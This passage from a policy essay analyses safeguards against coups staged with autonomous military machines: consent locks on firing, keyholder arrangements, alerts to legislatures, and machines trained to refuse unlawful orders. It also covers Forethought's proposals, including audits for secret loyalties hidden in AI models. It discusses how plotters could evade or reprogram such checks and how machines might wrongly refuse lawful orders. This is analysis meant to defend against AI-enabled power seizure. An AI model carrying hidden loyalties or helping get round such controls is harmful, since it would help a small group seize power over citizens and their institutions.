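Plotters could restore the threat with a few human riflemen. If the guard commander thinks there is a 25% chance that the men beside the machines will shoot, he should open the gate however good the lock is. But needing those men makes the plot harder to keep secret. If each recruit has an independent 2% chance of exposing it, ten recruits will expose it 18% of the time and a hundred will expose it 87% of the time. A lock that forced plotters to recruit a hundred soldiers instead of ten might stop the attempt without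 anyone asking for consent to fire.

The case for a lock is probably strongest just after a takeover, when new rulers may want to fire on crowds. The lock's value depends on how quickly they can replace whoever gives consent. In Bolivia in 2019, security forces fired on protesters within days. In Guinea, the massacre at the opposition rally came nine months after the coup, which would have been long enough to appoint a new authority or rewire the machines. In both countries, people did the shooting, with weapons that a lock of this kind would not cover.

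### Who holds the keys

Who holds the key matters more in these five cases than how the lock is engineered. If the president had held the only key, Allende, Erdoğan and Talon would surely have refused the plotters, Mugabe would have refused as long as he dared, and Yoon would have approved his own request.

If the top military commander had held the key to the lock, Chiwenga and Pinochet would have approved the use of force in their own coups. Akar refused to endorse the Turkish coup even as a captive, so he might well have withheld consent too. Benin's chief of staff also seems to have been a captive, and nobody can say whether he would have consented.

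Requiring consent from both would have blocked most of these plotters, but perhaps not Yoon, whose army command was already carrying out his orders. Blocking him too would have required giving a key to someone outside the executive, such as the speaker of the assembly or a senior judge.

A key also puts its holder in danger. President Keïta of Mali resigned on television a few hours after soldiers detained him, and plotters who can force a captive to resign can probably also force him to use his key. If the holder resigns or dies, the key may pass lawfully to a successor the plotters have chosen.

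American policy keeps such decisions inside the executive. Under the Department of Defense directive, three senior Pentagon officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive the review when military need is urgent. According to Nguyen and Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, the June 2026 memorandum places accountability for military AI in the chain of command rather than with outside regulators. The memorandum defines that chain as one through which people exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". An officer might argue from those words that an order to arrest legislators falls outside the chain, but the memorandum assigns no one outside the executive to decide whether he is right.

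Trump's White House memorandum also orders agencies to ensure that no commercial entity or adversary can disable a military AI system or prevent its use, which rules out a lock whose key belongs to the manufacturer. A good argument for this rule is that a company able to switch off an army could choose the winner of a coup, and Forethought counts the heads of AI companies among the most likely plotters. But the order mentions only companies and adversaries, so Congress could still give a key to a court or to its own leaders without contradicting it, although any president would probably object that this interfered with his command of the armed forces.

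### When the lock disarms the defenders

Governments also need to be able to use lethal force against plotters. Turkey's police fought the plotters there, and De Bruin found that counterweights to the army work mainly because their members are willing to resist. If loyal machines also needed a person's consent to fire, a few plotters with rifles could capture that person and then face defenders that couldn't shoot back. The person might also be unreachable. Erdoğan could not reach Akar on the night of the coup, and in Benin the lieutenant colonel's calls to two generals went unanswered.

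A lock on both sides' machines also favours whichever side moves first, because taking a position requires no consent but driving someone out of it might. Plotters choose when to begin, and if they reach the broadcaster before the government's machines do, the lock helps them stay there.

Exempting the presidential guard would solve the problem only if the guard were loyal. Niger's guard led the 2023 coup there, and plotters would find an exempt unit the most attractive place to work from. Similarly, machines allowed to return fire automatically at a fixed site, such as the palace, might keep defending it after plotters had taken it over.

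### Consent before machines deploy in the capital

If a lock on firing acts too late, a government could require consent before autonomous forces move into the capital. This rule would cover convoys like the ones that entered Harare, and it would also cover unarmed vehicles if it applied to every machine under military command. But it would not cover the port of Valparaíso or the bridges in Istanbul, because neither city is a capital. It would also not cover anything plotters did with people or machines already in the capital, which might include the detentions and the seizure of Benin's television station.

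A consent rule for the capital would build on existing policy. The Department of Defense directive already requires a new review when an approved weapon's intended missions or surroundings change substantially, and it requires autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within set limits of time and place. The consent rule would extend those limits to movement.

Several keyholders would be better than one. Suppose that in a crisis each holder independently has a 20% chance of siding with the plotters or coming under their control, and that the others all respond and judge the request correctly. With one holder, plotters get consent 20% of the time, and a government facing a real emergency gets it 80% of the time. If any three of five holders must agree, plotters get consent about 6% of the time and the government 94%. If all five must agree, plotters almost never get consent, but the government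 gets it only 33% of the time.

These figures depend on the holders being independent. A president who appoints all five may be able to carry out a self-coup just by phoning them. He might also avoid the rule lawfully by declaring an emergency, or by ordering a parade or an exercise weeks in advance and then leaving the machines in place. A legislature that his party controls could repeal the rule.

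Wrongful refusals are a bigger problem than they first appear, because ordinary emergencies are far more common than coups. In Choulis and colleagues' data, 2.5% of country-years, or one in 40, had a coup attempt. If a country sent machines into its capital for good reasons 25 times a year, it would do so about 1,000 times for each year with an attempt. If keyholders wrongly refused only 5% of those requests, they would refuse 50. Most of these refusals might only delay a traffic cordon, but one could leave people on rooftops during a flood or hold back help after a bombing.

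Letting machines deploy for two hours while the keyholders decide would reduce the harm, but only about two and a half hours separated Yoon's announcement from the assembly's vote. Exempting rescue vehicles because they carry no weapons creates a similar problem, since an ambulance can block a gate.

### Consent to detain officials or cut communications

A narrower rule would let machines move freely but forbid them to detain senior officials without a judge's approval. This rule deserves attention because Matthews found that coup attempts were significantly more likely to succeed when plotters captured the leader. It might have applied to the guarding of Mugabe and the order to remove lawmakers from parliament.

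The machines would have to recognize a detention, though. Vehicles around a president's house look much the same whether they are protecting him or confining him, and Moyo assured Zimbabweans that Mugabe was safe. A workable rule might depend on whether the official can leave when he wants to. The machines would then need a way to ask him, and a captive might not answer honestly.

A prosecutor or judge who sided with the plotters could defeat a warrant requirement by issuing a warrant, and emergency laws in some countries allow detention without one. But banning machines from ever detaining a president would be worse. When investigators tried to arrest South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol in January 2025, his security service resisted them. Machines under such a ban could not have helped the investigators, and if they also treated every attempt to detain a president as a coup, they would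 have defended Yoon against the arrest.

Rules on communications would cover jamming radios and mobile phones, ordering a network shutdown, and taking over a broadcaster. These rules matter most in the first hours, when officers are trying to find out what their colleagues will do. But a telecommunications minister can often lawfully order a shutdown, which the companies' own staff carry out, so a restriction on military machines would miss it.

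Wrongly refusing an order to cut phone service could also be deadly if someone was about to set off a bomb by phone. A security force might need to cut service to a few streets for 20 minutes, but it rarely needs to do so to a whole country overnight. The rule could therefore allow small, short interruptions and require a judge's consent for anything larger. Requests for consent would need a separate channel, or the plotters' shutdown order could also cut off the people who must approve it.

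### Alerts to the legislature and the courts

An alert tells people outside the executive that machines have entered the capital, or that somebody has changed the lock or the list of people whose orders the machines follow, but it doesn't block any of these actions.

Alerts about military movements would often add little. Residents of Harare saw the armoured vehicles, and Yoon announced martial law on television. Alerts would be more valuable for changes that nobody can see from the street and that a plotter might make months before he acts.

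It also matters who receives an alert. A message to one committee chair gives the plotters one person to detain, and he can't be sure that anyone else knows. The same message to all 300 members of South Korea's assembly would have been a public signal, so each member could have set off for the chamber expecting others to be there.

A president could lawfully weaken such a system by classifying the alerts or restricting who sees them. He could also comply so slowly that the warning was useless. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that an American president who sets up a new combatant command must notify Congress within 60 days. That is reasonable for a reorganization, but every coup attempt in the table was over in less time.

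False alerts do less harm than false refusals because the machines keep working, but alerts can still do damage. People stop reading frequent alarms, an accurate alert can reveal a secret operation against terrorists, and a false one sent to hundreds of politicians might persuade some officers that a coup had begun.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

Training machines to refuse unlawful orders would restore the risk of refusal that a coup plotter could otherwise avoid by using robots. Such training could cover every kind of act, including those nobody thought to list. It would also work if the plotter held every key, as long as he hadn't changed the training.

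But plotters usually claim to be acting lawfully. Yoon still says his decree was lawful, and the Constitutional Court took until April 2025 to remove him. Robots outside parliament would have had to decide within minutes whether to obey a formal order from the head of state. If they were loyal to both the law and the head of state, with neither ranked above the other, as in the Forethought scenario, they might well have carried it out.

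Designers could avoid much of this by choosing a few acts that machines must always refuse, such as keeping legislators out of their chamber. A machine can check a short list far more easily than it can interpret a constitution. But fixed rules would be wrong in unusual cases. For example, machines with this rule would let legislators walk into a chamber that had a bomb in it.

Those in charge could also remove the refusals by lawful means. Before an autonomous weapon is fielded, the Department of Defense directive requires proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is a sensible precaution against malfunctions, but a commander who wanted obedience could call a refusal a malfunction and have it corrected the same way.

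Machines would also vary less than people in whether they refuse orders. In the earlier example, a coup failed because 30% of the soldiers who had joined it did nothing useful. A thousand robots running the same software would probably all obey or all refuse. In a real invasion, a single misjudgement could therefore disable an entire force, and an enemy would have a strong reason to try to cause one.

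### What Forethought proposes

Instead of a lock on lethal force, Forethought recommends that AI developers write rules against helping with coups into their contracts and their model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. Several independent groups would try to make the models break those rules. Auditors would check the models, their training data and their training code for secret loyalties. Developers' internal security would have to work even against their own executives.

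The audits would matter for a release lock too, because a supplier that could hide a loyalty in a robot could also hide a way around the lock. But the audits may not be good enough, and Forethought itself says secret loyalties could be very difficult to detect, especially if the company is technically far ahead of its auditors.

It also recommends that developers share advanced capabilities with several independent parties, so that no small group has sole access to them. This protects against plotters who would rely on sole access, but it may help others, since more organizations would have systems that are good at designing weapons or breaking into networks. A compromise might be to share defensive tools and information widely but limit the most dangerous capabilities to a few institutions that monitor one another.

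Forethought recommends that governments strengthen oversight, with technical experts working for the legislature as well as the executive. It also recommends that government AI not serve partisan interests and that armies buy AI from several suppliers.

The last proposal would make refusals less uniform. Suppose that three independently built models each control a third of the machines, that each has an 80% chance of recognizing an unlawful order, and that losing a third of the machines is enough to defeat the coup. The plotters succeed only if all three models miss the order, which happens 0.8% of the time, compared with 20% for a single model. But if each model also has a 5% chance of refusing a lawful order, the army loses at least a third of its machines on 14% of lawful orders. Models trained on similar data would tend to make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

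Forethought considers the objection that a powerful leader could remove these protections before seizing power. It replies that nobody can unilaterally remove some of them, such as government oversight and terms of service that a company enforces by technical means. Others would be harder to remove once people saw them work well. Forethought also argues that a leader might never think of seizing power unless he had a clear opportunity. This fits Capozza's view that plotters move when the odds justify the risk.

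Events since April 2025 have weakened the part of that reply about terms of service. The Pentagon pressured a company that insisted on its limits. Under the White House memorandum, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. A company can still refuse to sell, but the government can buy from a competitor that sets fewer conditions. Oversight by legislatures and courts looks sturdier because a president can't cancel it with a procurement order.

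Forethought's most direct proposal is that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A limit on generals would be fairly easy to write. In the earlier model, with a reward of 1, plotters whose machines made up a fifth of the force could bring down a regime of strength 0.6, but plotters with a tenth could not. The limit would have to be much lower if the remaining machines did nothing in a crisis. A limit is also hard to apply to a president who, as commander-in-chief, commands all the machines. The president would have to share authority over some domestic uses with someone he couldn't dismiss.

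The United States may soon have to decide how to apply such a limit. Hegseth proposed a single Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn of 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that officials had set deadlines for the plan. According to the National Law Review, the president can create the command himself, but the Senate would have to confirm a four-star commander. Under the Senate committee's version, described by Liang, the command would develop and train autonomous forces but employ them through other combatant commands. That would give its commander less direct control over them without changing the president's authority.
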